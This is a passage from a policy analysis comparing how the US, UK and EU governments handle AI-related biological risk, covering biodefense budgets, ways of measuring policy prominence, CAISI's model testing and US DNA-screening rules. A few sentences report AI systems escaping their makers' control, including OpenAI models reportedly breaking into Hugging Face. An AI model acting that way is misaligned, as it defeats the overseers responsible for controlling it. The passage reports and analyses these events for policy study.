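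Responsibility for biodefense was also divided within the Pentagon, depending on whether a crisis was deliberate or natural and whether it happened at home or abroad. Experts at a June 2022 meeting wanted one person or office to take charge of the department's biodefense policy, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Expert Insights for the US Department of Defense* (2023). AI biological risk fits badly into such a system because it includes both misuse and accidents, and the AI company, the user and the victims could all be in different countries.

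Splitting responsibility among 16 agencies makes it more likely that one will recognize a new danger early, but also that several will claim it or that each will assume another is handling it. American readiness may therefore have been better suited to noticing AI biological risk than to deciding what to do about it, a difference that total spending does not show.

People often contrast this with the UK's small but centralized system, a fair description from 2023, when the government published its *UK Biological Security Strategy*. The strategy put the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, in charge and promised annual reports to Parliament. A single senior official would oversee the work across departments, supported by a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office. The strategy covered natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together, from monitoring threats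 to cleaning up contaminated sites.

In 2022 the UK's system for handling biological threats was small and only partly centralized. A 2018 strategy had brought the departments' work into one document, but the government described its arrangements before June 2023 as interim. The public inquiry into COVID-19 later called the UK's pre-pandemic structures for emergency planning labyrinthine.

The 2023 strategy is still useful evidence of prior readiness. When it was published, the body that became the AI Security Institute had one AI researcher, and the government was reorganizing mainly in response to the pandemic. But it is weaker evidence than the 2018 version because it mentions AI as one of several technologies creating new risks in biology.

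HERA was newer still, and put much of its first year's effort into recruiting staff and setting up working methods (HERA, 2022). But by April 2022 it had helped establish a €540.5 million EU stockpile for chemical, biological and radio-nuclear emergencies, according to the Pandora Report (2022), a biodefense newsletter. The EU was thus buying medicines for the usual categories of weapons. These preparations were for treating the victims of an attack, and gave the EU little ability to investigate who might carry one out or to judge whether a new technology made an attack easier.

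### Legal powers

In the US, a 2002 law requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who have access to them. The UK's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 restricts the development and transfer of listed agents. British regulators review risk assessments for work with genetically modified organisms, and since January 2022 ministers have been able to scrutinize synthetic biology deals on national security grounds.

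The Global BioLabs project scored countries on how well they manage biological risks. It gave the US 42 points out of 48 and the UK 40, despite the difference in their budgets, according to Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven*. But King's College London found that only one of the 27 countries with existing or planned BSL-4 laboratories had comprehensive legislation on dual-use research, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

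The EU strengthened its law after the pandemic. Agence Europe's *European Commission takes stock of Europe's health preparedness* lists new rules on cross-border health threats, a framework for emergencies and a stronger mandate for ECDC, which monitors infectious diseases. All of these concern outbreaks. EU export rules cover listed pathogens, but national authorities issue the licenses.

In 2022, none of the three governments had a law well suited to AI biological risk. Their powers applied mostly to organisms, laboratories and trade, whereas the risk from a chatbot comes from the advice it gives.

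### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The US has since cut back some of the agencies and programs that supported its readiness. In March 2025 HHS announced a reorganization that would cut about 10,000 jobs and move its preparedness office into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. USAID closed that July, and the State Department took over its remaining programs. In August HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS and USAID together had held 78% of the biodefense funding in 2022. If AI biological risk remained part of American policy through these cuts, the size of the health preparedness budget cannot be the reason.

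The UK has moved in the other direction. In 2025 the government announced a billion-pound network of biosecurity centers, according to its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, and by July 2026 it put the total at over £1.83 billion. About £1 billion of that is for the animal and plant health site at Weybridge, £580 million is for a new laboratory at Porton Down, and the remaining £250 million is for the UK Health Security Agency.

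The UK has improved coordination faster than it has built new facilities. The UK Government reported in July that fourteen departments and agencies now use a shared system for tracking biological threats, and that senior officials from across government meet every quarter. At that point, temporary laboratories were under construction at Weybridge, and the business case for the Health Security Agency's planned campus in Harlow was still awaiting final approval.

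HERA's budget was unchanged at €1.3 billion in 2023, but its €6 billion allocation runs only to 2027. Its funding after that depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which the member states must approve unanimously.

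## How to measure the prominence of a risk in policy

The legibility explanation links readiness to policy prominence, so testing it requires a measure of prominence as concrete as a budget or a laboratory count. There is no standard measure. Researchers who study government attention mostly count documents, but a government can mention a risk in every strategy it publishes without hiring anyone to work on it.

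### Four measures and their faults

A risk's prominence in policy can show in the share of strategies, speeches and other documents that mention it, and in the teams and posts that deal with it. It can also show in how much the government spends on it and in legal duties that carry penalties for ignoring them.

Words are the easiest measure to count, but they also take the least effort to produce. A minister can add a sentence about engineered viruses to a speech without taking anything away from another risk. Summaries can also change how prominent each risk appears. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, which summarises the EU's code for developers of general-purpose models, gives chemical or biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk but leaves out cyberattack and manipulation. The code gives all four the same status, but anyone counting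 words in such summaries would conclude that the EU is more concerned about biological weapons than about cyberattack.

Staff are a better sign of commitment because they cost money every year, but new teams are much more visible than old ones. A government with a large biodefense agency can assign AI biological risk to existing employees without changing its organization chart, while a government without one has to create a post, which shows up in the count. This measure could therefore understate prominence in the places where, under the legibility explanation, it should be highest.

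Spending is also a less reliable measure than it looks. In May 2025 the European Commission opened a €9 million tender for help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). One of its six lots is for CBRN risks. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar work, including workshops, private tests and regular briefings, for each of the five lots that cover particular risks. Dividing a contract this way gives every risk a place by design, so the CBRN lot shows that the Commission wanted help with the subject, but not that it ranked CBRN above manipulation. Costs also differ between risks, and a large biology budget may only mean that laboratory trials are expensive.

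Secrecy affects both staff and money as measures. CAISI, the US testing center, signed agreements with three AI companies in May 2026 that allow testing in classified environments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total doesn't show how many concerned biology.

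Binding force is the hardest measure to fake, since legislators have to agree on a rule and companies usually object to it, but it is also rare. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on how well they cover 29 risks. A risk gets 0 if the document doesn't mention it, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. When the post groups the risks into eight broad categories, only 2% of the scores are 3s, and almost all of those belong to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Used alone, this measure would mostly show that the EU regulates technology companies and the US and UK tend not to, but little about how prominent biological risk is.

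### Absolute and relative prominence

Suppose a testing body has 20 staff, four of whom work on biology. A year later it has 80, eight of whom work on biology. On this measure, the absolute prominence of biology has doubled, but its relative prominence has halved, from 20% of staff to 10%.

The legibility explanation predicts how relative prominence differs across governments, but its prediction about change over time is partly about absolute prominence. In the hypothetical case, biology has kept its staff, as the explanation predicts, even though its share has fallen steeply.

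Relative prominence also depends on which risks are compared. Cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation are reasonable choices because the EU's code lists them alongside CBRN, and because they differ in how much institutional support they had beforehand. But they leave out issues governments care about a great deal, such as privacy and discrimination, so biological risk could be prominent relative to these three and still be a small part of AI policy.

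### Counting by hand and by machine

The Comparative Agendas Project, a network of about two dozen research projects, has developed the best-known way of counting policy attention. Its researchers sort laws, news stories and other items using a shared list of topics. Bevan (2015), in *Gone Fishing*, defines policy attention as "the substantive focus of the policy used, proposed or discussed" in each item. The topics stay much the same, so researchers can follow a subject such as health insurance across countries and decades.

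AI biological risk fits poorly into the 21 major topics and 220 subtopics of the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook*. Nuclear arms have their own subtopic, but biological weapons and AI do not, so a coder could reasonably file a law on AI and pathogens under computers, disease prevention or civil defense. The codebook sensibly advises analysts who want every case on one issue to read the summaries filed under related subtopics too, though this is slow.

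The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a joint project of CSET and Purdue University, avoids part of this problem by collecting only documents about AI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that an annotator reads each document, decides which of 77 codes apply, and then reviews the result with a second annotator. To check reliability, two separate pairs coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it fell as low as 0.43 for individual codes, so the counts for some codes are more trustworthy than for others.

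The archive is also weighted towards the United States. Of the 168 documents its staff had fully annotated by July 2024, 140 were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. AGORA generally leaves out laws that predate modern machine learning, and it cannot include unwritten practice. It would exclude the 2002 US law that requires laboratories to register dangerous pathogens, which is one of the stronger rules on biology that any of the three governments has. Leaving out such laws hides some of what a well-prepared government already does.

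AGORA now has more than 1,000 documents, and researchers at MIT have used a language model to score them for 24 kinds of risk. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that they first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test for a method then used on a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* discards one result because the model misinterpreted the phrase "governance failure". Another page of the repository warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered whenever a document uses the language of governance.

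The closest thing to a published count of policy documents that mention biological risk comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyzes 684 US federal AI documents, both proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. It reports that 112 of them (16%) mention "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", and that 48 of those describe measures in some detail.

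These numbers may belong to a different risk, because an appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of this category and fraud. If the definitions are right and the names are wrong, 160 documents (23%) mention weapons and cyberattacks, 62 of them in detail. Some evidence for this is that only 20% of the documents labelled as fraud mention the finance sector, which would be odd if they were about fraud but not if they were about weapons.

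Neither number measures biological risk alone, because the category also includes hacking and autonomous weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the same category in a survey of 272 experts. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% even with practical safeguards, but their answers can't show how much of their concern was about biology. No published count of biological or CBRN mentions appears to cover the US, the UK and the EU on the same terms.

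The American data allow a rough comparison with loss of control, meaning AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. It comes up in 38 of the 684 documents, while weapons and cyberattacks get three or four times as many mentions. Hung and colleagues observe that risks which match established regulatory categories tend to get wider coverage. The legibility explanation predicts this pattern, but the method could also produce some of it. A person or a language model can more easily recognize a risk with a familiar name, so the count would be higher even if officials had written equally about every risk.

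The forum post also concludes that governance follows existing institutional capability, but its scores support the legibility explanation less than this conclusion suggests. Alignment and control has the highest average, 1.04 out of 3, while security and conflict averages only 0.73. The post attributes the high alignment score to relevant work that AI companies already do, and those companies' policies are among the 21 documents. Company routines seem to shape these scores at least as much as security agencies' routines do. The scores are also one person's judgments, which no second coder checked.

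### Biology's share of three official lists

Biology's share of official risk lists is a rough substitute for a proper count. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four "specified systemic risks": CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET notes that companies that follow the code must always assess all four. CBRN therefore makes up a quarter of the list.

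The Commission's tender has five lots for particular risks, the same four plus "sociotechnical risks", so CBRN's share is 20%. Counting the sixth lot, which pays for software to test AI agents, would lower that share to 17%. Biosecurity is one of three areas named in CAISI's official role, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with companies reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions to the center.

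The comparison is unfair as it stands because the EU lists combine biology with three other kinds of weapon and the American list does not. The table shows four ways of counting, and each treats all items on a list as equally important.

| Way of counting | EU code | EU tender, five risk lots | CAISI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count whichever item includes biology | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
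| Merge chemical and biological into one item, with radiological and nuclear as another | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Give every kind of weapon its own item | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Keep all weapons as one item and divide its share equally among the kinds named | 1 of 16 (6%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

CAISI's list gives biology the largest share under every counting method, but the size of its lead depends on the method. CAISI's share is a third larger than the code's in the top row and four times as large in the bottom row, although both rows measure the same policies.

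Even the order of these shares is unreliable. The description of CAISI's role lists its three risks after "such as", so they are only examples. Two more examples would reduce biology's share to 20%, below CBRN's 25% in the EU code. The code also has a longer list of 14 model capabilities that could lead to systemic risk. CBRN is one of them, so its share of that list is 7%.

Drafting decisions about other risks can also change the CBRN share. Early drafts of the code included infringement of fundamental rights among the core systemic risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and the drafters later moved it to a category that companies consider only if they find such a risk. Moving it back would cut the CBRN share from 25% to 20%, even if the text on CBRN stayed the same. Inclusion on a list is good evidence that officials take a risk seriously, but the percentages are close to meaningless.

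### Comparing unlike governments

Some difficulties would remain even with perfect coding. The three governments produce different kinds of documents, and a count usually gives them equal weight. In the American data, a narrow bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA also divides large laws, such as the annual defense authorization act, into separate entries for each part that deals with AI. A parliament that preferred short laws on single subjects would have fewer entries for the same amount of policy.

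Totals for the EU are hard to compare with those for the US and UK. Counting only EU institutions leaves out any work on AI and biology by French or German defense laboratories, while the American and British totals can include such work by their own laboratories. Adding the member states would be fairer in one sense, but it would mean comparing two national governments with the EU and all its member governments combined.

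It would also raise translation problems. AGORA concentrates on documents in English, which is enough for EU law but not for the policies of most member states. Some words also have no exact English equivalent. The German *Biosicherheit* can mean protection against accidents or against deliberate misuse, so a search for that word would return documents about both.

A count of mentions at one moment can't separate a lasting priority from a reaction to the news. Cyber incidents and misbehaving AI agents have dominated discussion of AI risk in 2026, particularly since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Even before that, ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026) listed cybersecurity among the areas where the year's international expert review found the strongest evidence of real harm. Speeches from the autumn of 2026 would probably show biology becoming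 less prominent, even if no government had moved any biologists to other work.

### A scoring rule

One workable way to measure prominence is to apply the forum post's 0 to 3 scale to staff and money as well as documents. Each government gets a score on each measure for biological risk, then for cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation.

| Score | Words | Organization | Money | Binding force |
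|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main policy documents do not mention the risk | No office is responsible for it | No known public spending | No rule or voluntary agreement covers it |
| 1 | A mention without specific measures | An office handles it among other duties | Money for a wider program that includes it | Guidance or voluntary commitments |
| 2 | Specific measures | A dedicated team or post | A dedicated budget line or contract | A legal duty without penalties in force |
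| 3 | Specific measures that later documents renew | A dedicated team and a named senior official who answers for the risk | Dedicated funding that has outlasted one budget | A legal duty with penalties in force |

The score for biology is its absolute prominence. Its relative prominence is that score minus the average score of the other three risks. If biology scores 2 for organization and the others score 2, 1 and 0, its relative prominence is +1.

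The four measures should stay separate, because adding them up would let a government make up for missing staff with speeches. One government counts as giving biology more relative prominence than another only if it leads by at least a full point on two measures other than words. A smaller gap could easily come from judging a borderline case differently. The scale is also coarse. Dedicated contracts worth €1 million and €100 million both score 2, so the actual sums should appear next to the scores.

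Comparisons should group risks the same way for each government. If one government deals with CBRN as a whole and another separates out biology, the comparison should use CBRN for both, without trying to calculate biology's share. EU scores cover EU institutions, with relevant work by member states noted separately. Where secrecy hides staff or spending, the score should be a range from the level that public information supports up to 3. A conclusion that holds at only one end of that range is unreliable.

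Scoring at two dates, the end of 2025 and December 2026, helps to separate lasting commitments from the year's news. In the EU, for example, the code of practice is a "voluntary tool", but the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are law. They took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CBRN therefore scores 2 for binding force at the end of 2025 and 3 in December 2026. Cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation get the same scores because the same duties cover them, so CBRN's relative score is zero on both dates.

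## The United States executive: biodefense agencies and AI testing

The US had by far the largest biodefense establishment of the three governments in 2022, so the legibility explanation should fit its executive branch best. If existing agencies made AI biological risk prominent, they should have taken it up early, spent money on it and kept working on it after the presidency changed hands. Some of that happened, but the White House usually acted before the agencies did, and very little funding followed.

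### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave several departments work on AI and biology.

| Task | Lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI and CBRN threats | Homeland Security | Delivered April 2024, published that June |
| Study of AI and biosecurity | Defense, which commissioned the National Academies | Published March 2025 |
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Issued April 2024, replaced November 2026 |
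| Reports from developers of the largest AI models | Commerce | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models | Commerce and Energy | Continuing, with CAISI as the main contact for companies |

HHS, which had most of the federal biodefense money, led none of these tasks. The order brought no new funding, which only Congress can provide, so departments had to use their existing staff and budgets. Already having weapons specialists probably helped, because without them the government would have had nobody to give the work to.

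The reporting duty, the most novel part, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological models are much smaller than leading chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold.

Training the biological model Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations, according to Melissa Hopkins in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. That is about 22 times the order's reporting threshold for biological models but only a 44th of its general threshold. President Donald Trump had revoked the order by the time Evo 2 came out in February 2025, so Evo 2's developers no longer had to report anything. A scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Hopkins works, still evaluated the model's safety.

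A threshold based on the number of calculations used to train a model is a crude way to find dangerous models. Hopkins points out that training data may give a small biological model more worrying abilities than a much larger chatbot has. She wants officials to also consider how general a model is and how easily it works with other tools. Still, the threshold gave officials a reason to look at biological models.

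Homeland Security's report came from its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The office concluded that AI could make such weapons more accessible and attacks more likely to succeed. It also concluded that gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules could make dangerous research outcomes, intended or not, more likely as AI spread. The office's staff already dealt with these weapons, and they fitted AI into their work within about six months, much as the legibility explanation predicts.

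But the office wrote the report because the president ordered it to. Three months before the order, seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would allow outside testing for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the convergence of AI and biology as "a new boutique issue" two years earlier. This recollection is imprecise, but it dates serious interest there to some months after the order.

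The White House also had its own biosecurity team, led in 2023 by its top biosecurity official, Raj Panjabi. If that team pressed for the biological provisions, then a small biodefense office within the president's staff did help put AI on the agenda. Part of the legibility explanation would still hold, but the large agencies and their budgets would be mostly irrelevant to how the risk first became prominent.

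### What outlived the order

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had proposed a regulation to make AI developers' reports routine but had not finished it, so the reporting duty lapsed, along with its biological threshold. In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report by Sherwood-Randall from Harvard's Belfer Center, was still calling for federal rules based on thresholds for computing power and biological capability.

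The studies survived the revocation. The National Academies published theirs two months later and concluded that AI tools could design simple biological molecules but not self-replicating pathogens. That conclusion is less reassuring now that the Stanford team has made a synthetic virus. In its fiscal year 2026 budget request, the administration proposed dissolving the office that produced the Homeland Security report.

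DNA screening is the clearest example of a Biden policy that returned under Trump. Biden's order had required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Trump's Executive Order 14292, from May 2025, renewed this requirement, according to Hopkins, although his administration had dropped the duty on AI developers.

The legibility explanation accounts for this quite well. Agencies had attached safety conditions to research grants for decades, whereas nobody in government had a routine for inspecting the training of AI models. But DNA suppliers and AI developers also wanted different things. A later article, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026), attributes the momentum behind screening partly to bipartisan agreement on national security and partly to companies that wanted the requirements in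 law. A DNA supplier that already screens its orders loses business to rivals that don't, so it gains from a rule that binds everyone. AI developers had no such clear commercial reason to want the reporting duty, and the administration saw regulation of AI as a threat to American leadership. Either difference could explain why only the screening provision survived.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

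The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In an October 2024 memorandum, the president directed the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of new models for risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning how far an AI system can act without human direction. The Department of Energy kept responsibility for nuclear risk.

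In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it its current focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That focus no longer included system autonomy.

This is some of the best American evidence for the legibility explanation. A new administration disliked the word "safety" enough to remove it from the institute's name, yet it kept the three risks backed by established security agencies and dropped the one that wasn't. The change doesn't prove that the agencies were responsible, because biology also had more developed tests in 2025, which would make it look more "demonstrable" to anyone. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, still called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, so the administration had not abandoned the problem of control.

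The Action Plan gave biosecurity its own section, with three measures. Federally funded institutions would have to use DNA suppliers with strong screening, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. OSTP would bring together government and industry to find a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. CAISI would work with national security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of AI models.

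Hopkins's guide to the plan lists several of its provisions, including the requirement for DNA screening, among the center's main recommendations. The center had also asked for CAISI to prioritize biosecurity. Its recommendations did not necessarily cause the policy, since many other groups also sent advice. Still, the documented advocates for action were specialists at a university. That fits the legibility explanation better in its looser version, in which a professional community, rather than the agencies, carries the categories from one administration to the next.

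Hopkins also wanted CAISI to be selective. She argued that running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological misuse would be hard to sustain and might draw attention to less serious dangers. She would start with the outcomes that matter most, above all pandemics, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them and test for those.

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were not yet public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A normal model may refuse a dangerous question, which shows the tester how well the refusal works but not what the model knows. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations through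 TRAINS, an interagency taskforce.

These are serious tests, and a company concedes a lot by giving access to a model without its safeguards. But the announcement doesn't mention biology, so it is unclear how much of the testing concerns biological risk.

### A small owner with several managers

CAISI has $10 million a year for all the risks it covers, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The 2022 federal biodefense budget was roughly 1,200 times as large. These figures somewhat understate the center's resources, because other agencies lend it specialists whose salaries it doesn't pay. But if a large biodefense establishment leads a government to spend heavily on AI biological risk, some of that spending should be visible at or near the body that tests the models. Instead, the administration proposed cutting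 the budgets of both NIST and CAISI, as CSIS noted with some alarm.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, one director lasted days in April 2026 and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. The center stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

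It is no longer clear who is in charge of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House to work under the two men. By November, staff had been asked to report there informally, two former officials told the Associated Press.

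Critics fear that politicians will soften or bury unwelcome findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center's managers include an official responsible for cyber risk but none responsible for biological risk, unless Kratsios's science office counts.

### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

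In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) writes that biosecurity is among the risks AI companies are supposed to control. But he points out that they largely decide for themselves what safeguards to use and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

The administration added deadlines in December. By the end of 2026, each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these deadlines is specific to biology. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

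A company could therefore meet every deadline without testing a model for biological risk. This may make little difference to most signatories, who already run such tests, but it means the accord adds almost nothing binding to American policy on biology.

The task force that negotiated these dates also fits the legibility explanation poorly. The administration created it to deal with AI as a whole. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and that it formally adopted its charter only in October. ABC News describes the accord as a response to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. No agency was responsible for that kind of risk in 2022, but events had still pushed it up the agenda.

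### Rules on DNA and dangerous research

The strongest rules apply to biological materials. On November 5, 2026, the White House published a new policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's own order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes from the 2024 framework. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

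Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has checked, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance.

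A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It should then score 3 on the scale for binding force, while American policy on testing AI models remains at 1.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. A future president could also rewrite the policy, since it is not a law. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market.

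Specialists gave the policy a qualified welcome. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of a report in Science. But he doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that not every way of making a dangerous pathogen involves buying synthetic DNA. She also favored more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

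NIST therefore has two demanding jobs, testing AI models and policing DNA screening, and lacks secure funding for either. It is a standards agency with no history in biodefense. The government gave it the work because it specializes in measurement, although the size of the biodefense budget would suggest that a biodefense agency would get the work.

Rules on dangerous research have moved more slowly. Executive Order 14292 also restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments and gave OSTP 120 days to replace the 2024 policy on such work, but OSTP missed the deadline. In August 2026 the Belfer report still recommended both a single legal framework for high-risk research and safety rules for every laboratory, regardless of who funds it. Such rules matter most for accidents, which testing AI models for deliberate misuse does little to prevent.

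### Does a large establishment absorb the risk well?

The Belfer report's recommendations address many gaps in the executive branch. Developers of advanced models have no federal duty to test for biological risk before release, monitor misuse afterward or report incidents. No federal office oversees access to sensitive biological data. The report recommends giving CAISI or a similar body the authority to set testing standards, and creating a team at HHS to coordinate biosecurity across the government.

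Many of the other gaps have little to do with AI. The report calls for a nationwide system to detect outbreaks and a way to determine quickly whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. In Goldsmith's interview, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, the report's lead author says that early warning is the critical missing element and that existing systems look only for pathogens on a list.

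Sherwood-Randall was the president's homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025, so she is partly describing problems that she and her colleagues left behind. If anything, this makes her more credible on the facts, and it suggests that the 2025 cuts alone don't explain the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) similarly calls the American system "structurally incapable" of dealing with certain kinds of threat.

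Panjabi focuses more on how officials decide that a threat has become serious. In 2023, White House Situation Room staff told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had agreed beforehand that sustained spread between people would trigger a larger response. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms and found that cases were not unusually high.

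He wants similar triggers for AI, each with an action attached:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or has an automated laboratory make it | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
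| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

Agreeing in advance on what counts as a dangerous threshold would help, because experts currently disagree about whether AI has crossed one. Panjabi cites Bill Gates's warning that AI passed a threshold for biological attack this year. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards, says in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Gates and Guerra may well have different thresholds in mind. Without an official definition, both can be right, and no one is required to act on either statement.

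Panjabi's specific pairings are less convincing. Officials would find out through independent testing that AI was helping untrained people, so it makes little sense to require testing only after they find out. The bird flu trigger worked because hospitals were already collecting the data, but AI companies hold most of the comparable information. Officials learn of misuse when a company chooses to tell them, as Anthropic did in September.

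This evidence counts against the idea that a large biodefense establishment absorbs a new risk well. It doesn't refute the legibility explanation, which is more about whether institutions recognize a risk than how well they handle it. The US executive has recognized AI biological risk under two very different presidents, but it has given responsibility for the risk to a weak body and set up tests that have no legal force.

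Concern about AI may also be rebuilding American readiness. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that growing fears about AI had led the administration to revive biosecurity work it had earlier cut. If the report is right, that is a further reason to measure readiness as it stood in 2022.

### The case for voluntary testing

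The government has a reasonable case for not making tests compulsory. NIST says the agreements help it share information with companies, encourage voluntary product improvements and are flexible enough to keep up with AI. Companies also have much of the expertise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of them while the government was "playing catch-up". A tester with a small staff needs help from a company's engineers, which a law can't easily compel even if it can force the company to hand over a model.

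The voluntary system can also adapt faster. CAISI renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the Action Plan within ten months of the plan's publication. The DNA screening policy took 18 months from the order that required it and won't fully apply for almost another year. Compulsory testing rules written at that pace could be outdated by the time they took effect. Participants in an expert discussion held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly pointed out that even the voluntary system has trouble keeping up.

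The arrangement is weakest when a company and the government disagree. CAISI can't delay a release if a test goes badly, and since it has stopped publishing, the public may never learn the result. Voluntary agreements also cover only the developers who sign them. Hopkins urged CAISI to approach the makers of the most capable biological models, some of whom work at universities and research institutes and have had little contact with national security agencies.

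Companies might not resist firmer rules. Sherwood-Randall consulted large AI developers for the Belfer report and says they want guidelines for testing before release and monitoring afterward. They may have been telling a former official what she wanted to hear, and Goldsmith suggests that established firms may welcome regulation because it burdens newer rivals. But OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one of the companies CAISI tests seems to think the agency is too weak.

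## The United States Congress and the biotechnology commission

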